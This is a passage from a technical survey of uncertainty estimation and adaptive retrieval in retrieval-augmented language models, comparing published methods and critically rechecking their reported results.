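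Neither disagreement between samples nor conflict between retrieved text and memory guarantees that the model will use the better source. A system that selects the retrieved text because the samples disagree should still check that the final answer matches that text. Measuring uncertainty again with the retrieved text in the prompt is a separate problem.

### Asking the model to resolve the conflict

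Another option is to have the model examine the conflict before it answers. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, call their version context-driven decomposition. A single prompt takes the model through five steps:

1. State the answer that the document supports.
2. State the answer from memory.
3. Compare the two.
4. If they conflict, find the claim responsible and judge whether it contradicts established facts.
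5. Resolve the conflict and give a final answer.

The first test was a worst case, using 500 questions from TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions. For each question, the prompt contained the most common misconception in place of a retrieved document, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 15.0% of the questions correctly with ordinary retrieval prompting and 62.0% with decomposition. There was no test without a document, so it is unclear how many of the remaining errors the misconception caused.

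The larger test used 2,250 documents that Gemini had altered in four ways. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Method | Names swapped | Logical contradiction | Dates shifted | Distracting evidence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory alone | 43.7% | 40.7% | 50.0% | 44.4% | 44.7% |
| Standard retrieval | 58.4% | 56.0% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 63.0% |
| Instruction to check for conflict | 79.3% | 75.4% | 70.0% | 69.2% | 73.5% |
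| Decomposition | 88.0% | 83.2% | 71.3% | 69.9% | 78.1% |

About two-thirds of the improvement came from simply instructing the model to override the document when it conflicts with established facts. Decomposition helped further when the false claim was easy to isolate, such as a swapped name, but had no clear advantage on shifted dates or distracting evidence. Of the four cases, shifted dates are the most similar to the library's outdated hours.

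The test involves more than choosing between two sources. Even standard retrieval from altered documents did much better than memory alone, so the documents must still have contained useful evidence. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and add that their automatic scoring may have given credit for hedged answers. The memory answer in step 2 is also an unreliable record of what the model knew, because the document is already in the prompt when the model gives that answer.

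Decomposition lowered accuracy on the unaltered documents, from 84.9% with standard retrieval to 67.2%. Because it gained 15.1 points on altered documents and lost 17.7 on unaltered ones, it improves overall accuracy only if more than 54% of the documents are false, and few search systems are likely to return so many false documents.

Chen and colleagues therefore tried a gate that would use decomposition only when it detected a conflict. Gemini compared the document with an estimate of the remembered answer and scored the contradiction from 0 to 1. Cases scoring above 0.7 went to decomposition, and the rest got standard retrieval. On the altered documents, the gate sent on 30% of cases and overall accuracy was 68.5%. Choosing 30% of cases at random would be expected to give

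0.7 × 63.0% + 0.3 × 78.1% = 67.5%,

so the gate gained only one percentage point over chance. A manual check had found a valid conflict in 92% of a sample of altered documents, which suggests that the gate missed most of them. Part of the reason may be that the model often had no correct memory for the document to contradict. The researchers had also chosen the threshold by looking at 100 examples from the same test set, which would tend to flatter the result.

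Gemini wrote the altered documents, answered the questions and served as the gate, so the results may partly reflect how one model handles its own text. On the same documents, three Claude models scored 76% to 79% with standard retrieval, and decomposition added only 2 to 5 points. Chen and colleagues also inserted into the reasoning a false statement that there was no conflict and that the model would trust the document. Gemini's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0%, while the Claude models' accuracy hardly changed. The written comparison of sources seems to have guided Gemini's answers but not Claude's, so a model's stated reason for choosing a source may not be the real one.

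## Whether uncertainty scores still work once text has been retrieved

Researchers developed most uncertainty scores for answers that a model gives from memory. When the prompt includes a document, how much the sampled answers differ also depends on how closely the model follows that document, even if what the document says is false.

Suppose someone asks when the town library opened, and the right answer is 1931. The table shows ten samples for each of four prompts.

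| Document in the prompt | Answers in ten samples | Entropy in bits | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1931 five times, 1928 three times, 1940 twice | 1.49 | right |
| True passage giving 1931 | 1931 ten times | 0 | right |
| False passage giving 1913 | 1913 ten times | 0 | wrong |
| Irrelevant passage on the town hall, which opened in 1913 | 1913 ten times | 0 | wrong |

If every document had this effect, all the scores would tie and the AUROC would be 0.5. Token probability would fail in the same way, because a model copying a date gives it a probability close to 1 whether or not the date is right.

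A general fall in uncertainty scores does less harm, because a new threshold can correct for it. The scores become useless only if, among answers generated with retrieved documents, wrong answers no longer score higher than right ones.

Uncertainty often falls when relevant text is retrieved, but not always. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) tested three recent open models, including Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, on questions they answered correctly both with and without relevant documents. The documents significantly raised the mean log-probability of the answers in 7 of 12 combinations of model and question set. On the questions people had typed into Google, none of the three models became significantly more confident, and two tended to become less confident.

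### Five constraints on an uncertainty score

In *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) set out five axioms for how an uncertainty score should change when a document is added to the prompt. They assume that the document is true and does not contradict itself. They tested seven scores against these axioms on Llama 2 and Mistral, each with 7 billion parameters, using three sets of questions and ten samples per question.

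The table lists the five constraints and the results for the graph score, which is one minus the average similarity between samples. The results are for Llama 2 on PopQA, a question set that includes many obscure subjects.

| Answer after adding the document | Document | Score should | Average score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Supports the answer | Fall | 0.23, 0.04 |
| Unchanged | Contradicts the answer | Rise | 0.23, 0.07 |
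| Changed | Supports only the new answer | Fall | 0.59, 0.04 |
| Changed | Supports only the old answer | Rise | 0.32, 0.12 |
| Unchanged | Irrelevant | Stay about the same | 0.26, 0.31 |

None of the seven uncertainty scores rose significantly when the retrieved document contradicted an answer that the model kept. When the model abandoned a right answer for a wrong one, significant rises appeared only on TriviaQA, and almost only for scores based on token probability. The scores should have risen in both cases, but the graph score fell. All seven scores fell, as they should, when the document corrected the answer. Irrelevant documents should leave the scores unchanged, but the results were mixed. With Llama 2, the versions that used the token weights from *MARS* came closest to staying the same, while with Mistral every score passed on PopQA but not on the other two datasets.

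Irrelevant text could also create agreement. For Mistral on PopQA, a randomly chosen document lowered the average graph score from 0.48 to 0.05, almost as far as the correct document did (0.03). Part of this drop may come from an instruction to answer in at most ten tokens, which was included only when the prompt had a document. On TriviaQA, a random document raised some of the scores.

A score that breaks a constraint may still be useful as a warning. The constraints concern how a score changes between before and after retrieval, whereas a warning system compares scores across different answers, all generated with documents. After retrieval, the right answers in the table average 0.04 and the wrong ones 0.07 and 0.12, so wrong answers still tend to score higher. But a threshold chosen using answers generated without documents would miss nearly all the wrong answers.

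The constraints also leave out many errors. The first four cover only about 1,080 of the 3,000 PopQA questions, judging from the published percentages. Many of the others must be questions on which the model gave one wrong answer without the document and a different wrong answer with it. Soudani and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out this case.

In their charts, retrieval usually lowered the AUROC, except when the prompt contained the correct document. To correct this, they multiply each score by

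1.20 − 0.05 × A − 0.05 × B − 0.90 × C,

where A is how closely the answers with and without the document agree, B is how well the document supports the old answer, and C is how well it supports the new one. All three range from 0 to 1. The best version gets B and C from MiniCheck, a model trained to judge whether a document supports a statement. An unchanged answer with full support has its score multiplied by 0.20. An answer that changed from a supported one to a contradicted one has its score multiplied by 1.15.

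With documents from a standard search program, the correction raised the average AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.682 to 0.761 for Llama 2 and from 0.710 to 0.725 for Mistral, though it lowered Mistral's AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.788 to 0.777. The corrected scores were about as good as those without retrieval, and sometimes better.

Since 0.90 of the weight is on C, the correction is mostly a check of whether the document supports the answer. The comparison does not include that check on its own, so it is unclear how much the uncertainty score adds. The correction also depends on the documents being true. In the library example, the false passage fully supports 1913, so the correction would multiply that answer's score by 0.30 and make the error look safer.

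### Predicting errors from the passages

Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, score the retrieved passages rather than the answer. They reason that a model is likely to be wrong if none of the passages helps it. In one of their examples, Gemma 2 was asked who sang a duet with Reba McEntire. It correctly answered Linda Davis when given one passage, but wrongly answered Trisha Yearwood when given another about McEntire's duets.

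The training data came from giving the model one passage at a time and recording its answer. A passage's usefulness is the average of two numbers: whether a 72-billion-parameter model judged the answer correct (0 or 1), and how strongly the passage supported the answer (0 to 1). A small network then learned to predict usefulness from the question and the passage. When the system is in use, the network scores each of the five retrieved passages. If the highest score is low, the answer may be unreliable.

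The table gives the average AUROC over six sets of questions, with all five passages in the prompt.

| Score | Gemma 2, 9 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Mistral, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the best passage | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| P(True), with samples and 20 worked examples | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Perplexity | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

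The usefulness score requires five runs of a small network, while semantic entropy requires ten more answers from the large model, each with five passages in its prompt. But the small network needs training on marked answers, and Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata trained a separate one for each model and question set. The other scores needed no such training, which gives the usefulness score an advantage in the comparison.

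One question set also strongly affects the averages. It includes questions about things that do not exist, on which the usefulness score averaged 0.81 and semantic entropy 0.59. Without this set, the usefulness score and P(True) tie at 0.80 on Llama.

How refusals were scored may explain part of the usefulness score's lead. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata counted a reply such as "This information is not available in the text" as wrong if it did not match the reference answer. Ten such replies have a semantic entropy of zero, so they count as a confident error. The same rule helps the usefulness score, because unhelpful passages tend to cause refusals and also get low usefulness scores. The difference would probably be smaller in a system that recognised refusals and set them aside.

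When the network learned to rank passages only by how strongly they supported the answer, its AUROC fell by 0.08 for all three models. It was therefore important for the network to learn from whether the model answered correctly with each passage, information that a general support checker does not have.

### Scoring fidelity and truth separately

A support check cannot tell a true document from a false one. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, therefore treat faithfulness, meaning that the documents support a claim, as separate from truth. Their method, FRANQ, estimates the chance that a claim is true as

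P(faithful) × P(true if faithful) + P(unfaithful) × P(true if unfaithful).

Suppose the model answers 1913 in the library example. If the three estimates are 0.9 for faithfulness, 0.8 for truth if faithful and 0.3 for truth if unfaithful, the estimated probability that the answer is true is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. The false passage makes the first estimate high, so only a low second estimate can reveal the error.

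FRANQ gets the first estimate from AlignScore, a separate model that checks support. For short answers, it gets the second from semantic entropy and the third from a score based on the graph of similarities between samples. For claims in long answers, the second is the probability of the claim's tokens with the documents in the prompt, and the third is their probability without the documents. The main version uses marked answers to convert the second and third scores into probabilities, with separate conversions for faithful and unfaithful claims.

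Fadeeva and colleagues mainly used the prediction rejection ratio and did not report AUROCs. A perfect ordering scores 1, while a score of 0 is no better than chance, as it is on the scale that Malinin and Gales used. The table gives averages over four sets of short questions.

| Score | Llama, 3 billion | Falcon, 3 billion | Llama, 8 billion | Gemma, 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRANQ, main version | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
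| Semantic entropy | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Graph score | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| FRANQ without marked answers | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| AlignScore alone | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

With 200 marked answers per question set, FRANQ beats the best single score that needs no training by only 0.01 to 0.02 for each model. Without marked answers, it does worse than the graph score on all four models. On short answers, then, separating faithfulness from truth helps only after someone has marked a sample of answers.

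Results on long answers were less stable. A version that used the same conversion for faithful and unfaithful claims scored 0.40 on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, the best result for that model, but −0.05 on the larger Llama model. This test had only 76 questions, and false claims seem to have been rare.

Fadeeva and colleagues also tested false documents by having GPT-4o add believable errors, such as a changed date or place, to half of the retrieved passages. AlignScore fell to −0.03, which is no better than chance. Semantic entropy still scored 0.45 on the smaller Llama model, compared with 0.53 in the main test. It probably still worked because the unaltered passages could support the right answer, so the samples could disagree. The library example has no unaltered passages, only the false one.

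FRANQ scored 0.48 in this test, but only after Fadeeva and colleagues changed its second component to the probability the model gives the answer without the documents. To know to make this change, a user would have to know in advance that the documents might be false. The change would also make true news look doubtful, because a model gives a low probability to a fact that changed after its training.

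### Accuracy and uncertainty across retrieval methods

*URAG* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight retrieval methods on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly using Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. It measured uncertainty by conformal prediction, which forms a set of all the answer options that are plausible enough. The cutoff is chosen using questions with known answers, so that the set includes the right option about 90% of the time. A larger set means more uncertainty. For example, if the cutoff is a probability of 0.2 and the four options have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, the set contains the first two.

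The cutoff comes from answers given with documents, so it isn't carried over from a different setting. For most of the retrieval methods, the sets of answer options contained the right one close to 90% of the time. This guarantee holds only on average over questions, so the sets could still often miss the right option when the search returns false documents.

Nguyen and colleagues report a correlation of −0.76 between a method's average accuracy and its average set size, so more accurate methods tended to be less uncertain. Recalculating from the published scores gives the same figure, but it depends heavily on one method, FiD, which runs on an older and weaker model. Without FiD, the correlation is only −0.33. Because the correlation compares averages across methods, it does not show whether set size separates right answers from wrong ones within a single method.

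Accuracy and uncertainty sometimes changed independently. Simple retrieval raised accuracy on scientific claims from 45% to 70% and reduced the average set from 2.59 options to 1.94. On health claims, it raised accuracy from 45% to 54%, but the average set stayed at about 2.6 of the three options. Retrieving more documents could also increase confidence without improving accuracy. With HyDE, which searches using a hypothetical passage written by the model, going from 10 to 500 documents left accuracy at 73% on a test about descriptions of code changes but reduced the average set from 2.38 options to 2.16.

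Irrelevant documents tended to increase uncertainty, the reverse of what Soudani and colleagues usually found. In one variant, every document came from an unrelated medical collection, and the prompt also showed the model its own earlier confidence. On claims from conversations, simple retrieval lowered accuracy from 43% to 34% and raised the average set size from 2.55 to 2.69 out of three options. The answer format may explain the difference. An irrelevant document adds no new choices when the options are fixed, but in an open answer every sample can copy the same name from the document or give the same refusal.

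### Documents that agree or disagree with memory

*RAGognizer* (Ridder, Lessel and Schilling, 2026) tested detectors on ConflictQA, a dataset that Xie and colleagues built from passages that support or contradict a model's remembered answers. The paper's own detector is a small classifier attached to a language model and trained together with it. The table gives AUROCs.

| Detector | Document contradicts memory | Document agrees with memory | No document |
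|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| RAGognizer | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| SelfCheckGPT, contradiction version | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Perplexity | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

All five detectors do better with a document than without one. This only seems to contradict Soudani and colleagues, because Ridder and colleagues define a hallucination as text that the supplied context does not support. By that definition, answering 1913 after reading the false passage is not a hallucination. A document makes unsupported text easier to detect because it provides something to check the answer against. The high scores are therefore not evidence that the detectors can recognise a false document.

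SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy both use repeated samples, but SelfCheckGPT does much better, possibly because it scores the answer being tested and not just the question. The sampling methods were tested on only 100 prompts per column, so the difference between 0.70 and 0.66 for semantic entropy could easily be due to chance.

### Why the results differ

The largest disagreement between studies comes from how they define an error. Checkers that test whether the documents support an answer did very well in tests by Ridder and colleagues, who counted a lack of support as an error, but poorly in tests by Fadeeva and colleagues, who counted false answers. The two groups used different checkers and measures, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But AlignScore fell to chance on altered passages, as one would expect of a method that treats the documents as true.

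The method of grading answers matters less when studies use uncertainty scores to predict the same thing. Soudani and colleagues required an exact match with the reference answer and used the flawed 2023 formula for semantic entropy, while Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata used a language model as judge and a corrected formula. Both tested a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on three of the same question sets. Semantic entropy averaged 0.71 in the first study and 0.72 in the second. The match may be partly luck, but it suggests that semantic entropy is still somewhat useful after retrieval, though far from reliable.

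The choice of model has a larger effect, especially on token probability. In Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata's tests on the same three question sets, perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.79 for Llama 3.1 and 0.64 for Gemma 2. Most scores based on probabilities or samples also did worse on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 than on smaller versions, and they suggest that the larger model makes fewer errors but with more confidence. None of these studies reports an AUROC for a model with more than 27 billion parameters, so it is unknown how well the scores work with documents on the leading models of 2026.

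## Using the signals to decide when to retrieve

Searching takes time and can bring misleading text into the prompt, so some systems search only when a warning score suggests that the model can't answer correctly from memory. Token probability and disagreement across samples can both trigger a search because neither requires a retrieved document. A context-memory conflict does require one, so it could trigger a second search but not the first.

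### When a search helps and when it hurts

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 questions about famous and obscure subjects, with and without the top paragraph from a Wikipedia search.

| | Right with the paragraph | Wrong with the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Right from memory | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong from memory | 17% | 49% |

Searching every time raised accuracy from 34% to 41%, but it also changed 10% of the answers from right to wrong. A system that searched only when it helped would have reached 51%. The retrieved paragraph contained the right answer for 88% of the questions that searching corrected, but for only 14% of those it made wrong.

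Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Decide Then Retrieve*, express the choice as a condition. A search is worthwhile if

P(search finds the right text) × P(model answers correctly from it) > P(model is right from memory).

If the first two probabilities are 0.7 and 0.9, their product is 0.63, so the system should search when the model gets a question right half the time, but not when it gets it right 80% of the time. The condition slightly understates the value of searching because it assumes that a model never answers correctly from the wrong text.

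An uncertainty score can estimate only the right-hand side, so the best threshold depends on the search engine as well as the model. The score can also be wrong about the model. For a self-consistent error such as the library's outdated closing time, no uncertainty rule would trigger a search, even though the library's current page would correct it.

### Popularity of the subject

The simplest rule relies on the popularity of the question's subject rather than on the model's output. Mallen and colleagues measured popularity by monthly Wikipedia page views and found that models answered questions about popular subjects more accurately. Larger models improved mainly on those subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, accuracy was 15% for a model with 6 billion parameters and only 19% for GPT-3.

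Their rule searches when the subject's page views fall below a threshold. They set a separate threshold for each of 16 types of fact, such as a film's director or a person's birthplace, choosing the value that gave the best accuracy on a development set. The best version reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 percentage points above the best method that treated all questions alike. When it didn't search, this version had GPT-3 write a background passage from memory before answering. Small models gained little because the rule had them search almost every time.

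The popularity rule needs a named subject, and some questions don't have one. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieve Only When It Needs*, give this as a reason for the rule's poor results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions. Popularity also doesn't show whether a fact has changed. A famous museum may have new opening hours that the model has never seen.

### Doubtful tokens: FLARE and DRAGIN

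A long answer may need several searches, each for a different fact. FLARE, which Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, introduced, makes the decision one sentence at a time:

1. The model drafts the next sentence without new documents.
2. If every token has a probability at or above a threshold, the system keeps the sentence.
3. If any token falls below it, the system turns the draft into a search query.
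4. The model rewrites the sentence with the retrieved documents in the prompt.

Suppose the draft is "The architect of the library was Edith Marlow", "Edith" has a probability of 0.15 and the threshold is 0.4. The system searches, but first removes "Edith" from the query so that a wrong name won't skew the results. Half of the guessed name stays in the query, because "Marlow" has a probability of 0.95 once the model has written "Edith". Another version of FLARE has a model write a question about the doubtful phrase, such as "Who was the architect of the library?"

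Jiang and colleagues tested FLARE on an OpenAI model from the GPT-3.5 family. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining facts from different articles, 28.2% of answers exactly matched the reference without retrieval, 39.4% with a single search and 51.0% with FLARE. Searching at every sentence, with the whole draft as the query, reached 48.8%. Most of the gain therefore came from repeated searches with better queries, not from choosing when to search. Choosing when to search seems to matter more on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require reasoning. A single search lowered accuracy on these questions from 72.9% to 68.6%, while FLARE raised it to 77.3%. Accuracy fell when FLARE searched for more than half of the sentences.

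Su, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DRAGIN*, object that a low-probability token may not matter to the answer. Their score for each token is

entropy × highest attention from any later token × s,

where s is 0 for common function words such as "of" and 1 for other words. Attention measures how strongly the model draws on one token when processing another. Suppose the model hesitates equally over six names, for an entropy of 1.79, and a later token gives the chosen name an attention of 0.5. The score is 0.90. An adjective with the same entropy but a highest attention of 0.1 scores 0.18. A threshold of 0.6 would trigger a search for the name but not for the adjective. The system then cuts the text at the doubtful token, searches using the earlier words that received the most attention there, and continues from the cut.

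On HotpotQA, another set of questions that combine facts, DRAGIN reached 31.4% exact matches with the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. FLARE reached 18.0%, less than the model achieved without retrieval (22.3%). Combining DRAGIN's timing with FLARE's queries gave 26.2%, so both parts of DRAGIN's method helped. But on a reading comprehension set, a single search based on the question scored 19.6%, compared with 18.5% for DRAGIN. In one test, accuracy stayed between 29.3% and 30.4% as DRAGIN's threshold varied from 0.3 to 1. Su and colleagues take this as a sign of stability, but it could also mean that exactly when the model searches matters little.

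### Disagreement between languages, models and hidden states

Rowen, the method of Ding and colleagues, is designed to catch errors that a model repeats in every sample. The model answers the question, writes six paraphrases of it and answers each one in English. It then translates the paraphrases into Chinese and answers those too. The first score is the share of the six paraphrases whose English and Chinese answers agree in meaning. A second model also answers the English paraphrases, and the second score is the share on which the two models agree. The system multiplies the second score by a weight, adds it to the first, and searches if the total is below a threshold. If the answers agree across languages for three paraphrases and across models for five, the total with a weight of 1 is 0.50 + 0.83 = 1.33.

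With ChatGPT as the main model, Rowen raised the share of answers judged truthful on TruthfulQA from 47.9% to 59.3%, while running searches for only 23% of the questions. Ding and colleagues report a lead of 16.74% over the strongest competing method. That is a relative improvement over a method that scored 50.8%, but another method in their table scored 55.1%, so the lead was about 4 percentage points. They also count only eight model calls per question, although the steps described above require more than 30 if the system makes each call separately.

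SeaKR, by Yao, Qi and colleagues (2024), measures disagreement inside the model by comparing the hidden states behind several samples. Widely scattered states indicate high uncertainty. When uncertainty is high, the system searches and then selects the retrieved passage that lowers it most. This selection could favour a false passage, such as the one that made all ten samples agree on 1913 as the library's opening year.

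SeaKR needs access to hidden states, DRAGIN to attention scores and FLARE to token probabilities. For commercial models that supply none of these, *AB-RAG* (2026) uses agreement between samples as the confidence score.

### Thirty-five methods on the same questions

Each of these papers used different models and questions. *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compared 35 methods under the same conditions. Eight were published systems, including all the above except the popularity rule and *AB-RAG*, and 27 were simple rules based on uncertainty scores. The comparison used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 500 questions from each of six datasets. The search engine found Wikipedia passages by matching words. An answer counted as right if it contained the reference answer.

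Under a simple rule, the model first answers from memory, and a small classifier trained on other questions from the same dataset uses a score for that answer to determine whether to search. If the classifier triggers a search, the model answers again with the retrieved text.

The last column of the table comes from *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG* (Marina, Ivanov and colleagues, 2025), which used the same model and datasets. This column shows the accuracy of a system that searches once if the model's answer from memory is wrong and does not search otherwise. The last three datasets are multi-hop, meaning their questions require combining several facts.

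| Dataset | Never search | Always search once | Best simple rule | Searches per question by that rule | Best published system | Perfect decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.446 | 0.496 | 0.512 | 0.81 | 0.496 | 0.608 |
| SQuAD | 0.176 | 0.312 | 0.318 | 0.96 | 0.298 | 0.360 |
| TriviaQA | 0.636 | 0.610 | 0.662 | 0.28 | 0.666 | 0.736 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.318 | 0.374 | 0.384 | 0.98 | 0.456 | 0.500 |
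| HotpotQA | 0.286 | 0.410 | 0.414 | 0.99 | 0.438 | 0.460 |
| MuSiQue | 0.106 | 0.100 | 0.104 | 0.99 | 0.140 | 0.164 |

On TriviaQA, always searching was worse than never searching. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, the figures imply that searching corrected 16% of the answers and made 11% wrong, close to the results for GPT-3 in 2022. The best simple rule on Natural Questions used one of the graph scores and achieved only about a seventh of the gain over always searching that perfect decisions would bring. Perfect decisions are an unrealistic target, though, because they also benefit from lucky guesses.

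Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that simple uncertainty rules beat the published systems on single-hop questions, match them on multi-hop questions and are far more efficient. Their table only partly supports this. On Natural Questions, the simple rules' lead of 0.016 is eight questions out of 500, and each score has a standard deviation of about 0.02. On TriviaQA, DRAGIN scored slightly higher than the best simple rule. Selection also favored the simple rules, because the table shows only the best of 27 for each dataset, and the researchers reported each rule's score using the best-performing of several classifiers.

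The claim about multi-hop questions is weaker. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, no simple rule scored above 0.384, while IRCoT, a system that searches again after each step of reasoning, scored 0.454, a difference of 35 questions. The best simple rules ran a search on nearly every question, so they behaved almost like a system that always searches once. One search is often not enough. If someone asks where the architect of the town library was born, the first search may find only the architect's name, and a second is needed to find the birthplace. A fairer test would have used the uncertainty scores to decide when to stop a series of searches.

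Semantic entropy ranked between the best and the worst of the simple rules, scoring 0.504 on Natural Questions and 0.640 on TriviaQA. The rule based on P(True) triggered a search for every question in Natural Questions and none in TriviaQA, so it did not distinguish between questions within either set.

### What the decision costs

The simple rules made at most two model calls per question. On Natural Questions, SeaKR made 14.6 and the full version of Rowen made 55.0. The difference is real, but the published counts for the simple rules appear to leave out the calls that generate extra samples. Each count equals one plus the number of searches, even when the score compares several samples. If the graph score used ten extra samples, its true count on Natural Questions would be about 12 instead of 1.8. Rules based on token entropy don't have this problem, and the best of them scored 0.506,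 nearly as high.

Always searching takes only one model call per question, but a call with a document takes longer. Mallen and colleagues found that adding a paragraph nearly doubled the response time of a 6-billion-parameter model. Suppose a call takes 1 unit of time without a document and 2 with one. Always searching then takes 2 units per question, while a rule that first answers from memory and then searches for a share r of the questions takes 1 + 2r on average. If we ignore the time for the search itself, the rule saves time only when it searches for fewer than half of the questions. Among the best simple rules in the table, only the one for TriviaQA does.

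### Good answers from poor judgements

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also tested how well each score predicted whether the model's answer from memory would be wrong. The table gives AUROCs, with averages over all six datasets in the last column. Adaptive-RAG is a trained classifier that reads the question and chooses between no search, one search and repeated searches.

| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Average |
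|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| SeaKR | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Adaptive-RAG | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| FLARE | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| DRAGIN | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Rowen, full version | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

DRAGIN gave the most accurate answers on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but the score it uses to trigger searches was no better than guessing at identifying what the model knew. It searched between two and three times per question on most datasets, so its good answers probably came from repeated searches and well-chosen queries. Across all the methods, answer accuracy had almost no correlation with AUROC, so a system's accuracy is poor evidence that its trigger works.

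The result for Rowen is not a fair test of the original method, because Moskvoretskii and colleagues used a Llama model. Ding and colleagues had avoided Llama models because of their weaker Chinese. If a model answers badly in Chinese, its Chinese answers will disagree with its English answers even when the English answers are correct.

### Moving a threshold to new questions

A deployed system will often face different questions from those used to set its threshold. To measure the effect, Moskvoretskii and colleagues trained each simple rule on one dataset and applied it to another. They describe the accuracy as robust because it usually fell by less than 4% of the original score. That loss is small, but the original gains were small too.

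On Natural Questions, the graph score lost an average of 3.3% after transfer, falling from 0.512 to about 0.495. This erased its advantage over always searching, which scored 0.496. On TriviaQA, the rule based on maximum token entropy lost 4.8%, falling from 0.650 to about 0.619, below the 0.636 the model scored without searching. Rules based on mean token entropy and semantic entropy also fell below that level.

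The number of searches changed more than accuracy did. The transferred rules tended to trigger more searches, probably because they were trained on datasets where searching usually helps and then applied to TriviaQA, where it usually doesn't. A few hundred labeled questions similar to those the system will face may therefore be more useful than a better uncertainty score.

### Rules that read only the question

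Marina and colleagues tried to decide whether to retrieve without first generating an answer. They tested 27 features, including the popularity of the people and things named in a question, how many facts a database holds about them, and whether the question asks for a count or a comparison. Deciding this way takes one model call instead of two. A few of the features still require a search first, because they measure whether the retrieved text is relevant.

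They report that at least one kind of feature matched the uncertainty rules on every dataset. But on Natural Questions, the best score was 0.498, compared with 0.512 for the graph score and 0.496 for always searching. On TriviaQA, the best was 0.640, compared with 0.636 for never searching. These rules mostly learned the better default for each dataset rather than which questions needed a search. Adding uncertainty scores to the other features did not help.

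None of the 27 features was designed to detect whether a fact changes over time. A rule that recognised questions about opening hours, prices or officeholders could trigger a search even when the model is confident.

### Larger models and faster searches

Chen and colleagues tested their rule from *Decide Then Retrieve* on Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 72 billion parameters. The model first answers from memory, and the system searches if the mean negative log-probability of the answer's tokens exceeds a threshold. Even their loosest threshold, 0.01, corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.99, so the system searches unless the model is almost certain.

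| | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Qwen2.5, 72 billion |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 22.8% | 31.9% |
| Always search | 35.8% | 38.8% |
| Threshold 0.001 | 37.9%, searching for 92% | 40.3%, searching for 84% |
| Threshold 0.01 | 37.8%, searching for 84% | 40.3%, searching for 71% |

The figures are exact-match scores averaged over five datasets. With the larger model, the looser threshold avoided another 13% of searches without lowering accuracy, which suggests that the model seldom needs a document when it is very confident. The gain over always searching is harder to interpret because the method also searched differently. It had the model write a passage about the question, searched separately with the question and the passage, and kept the documents closest to both.

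*Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) uses uncertainty to reduce waiting time rather than the number of searches. Most systems stop generating text while a search runs, which can take up to half a second. Zhang and Pei trained a small network to predict from the model's internal signals whether token entropy will rise above a threshold within the next ten tokens. If so, the search starts in the background while the model keeps generating. On Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, this cut the average response time from 9.2 seconds to 5.2, while exact matches on HotpotQA fell only from 69.2% to 68.7%.

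The network predicted rises in entropy with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.66 for the current token entropy. This score doesn't measure how well it predicts wrong answers. Of the searches it started early, 38.7% were false alarms, though most of the documents were useful later in the answer. The network also needs hidden states, so it can't run on most commercial models.

In Zhang and Pei's tests, ordinary retrieval searched more often than any other method and had the highest accuracy on three of four question sets, including TriviaQA. On TriviaQA, searching raised exact matches from 41.2% to 71.8%, but in the comparison by Moskvoretskii and colleagues it lowered accuracy. The two studies used the same size of Llama 3.1 with different prompts and search engines. If the search engine usually finds the right text, a trigger may save time without improving the answers.

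### Letting the model decide

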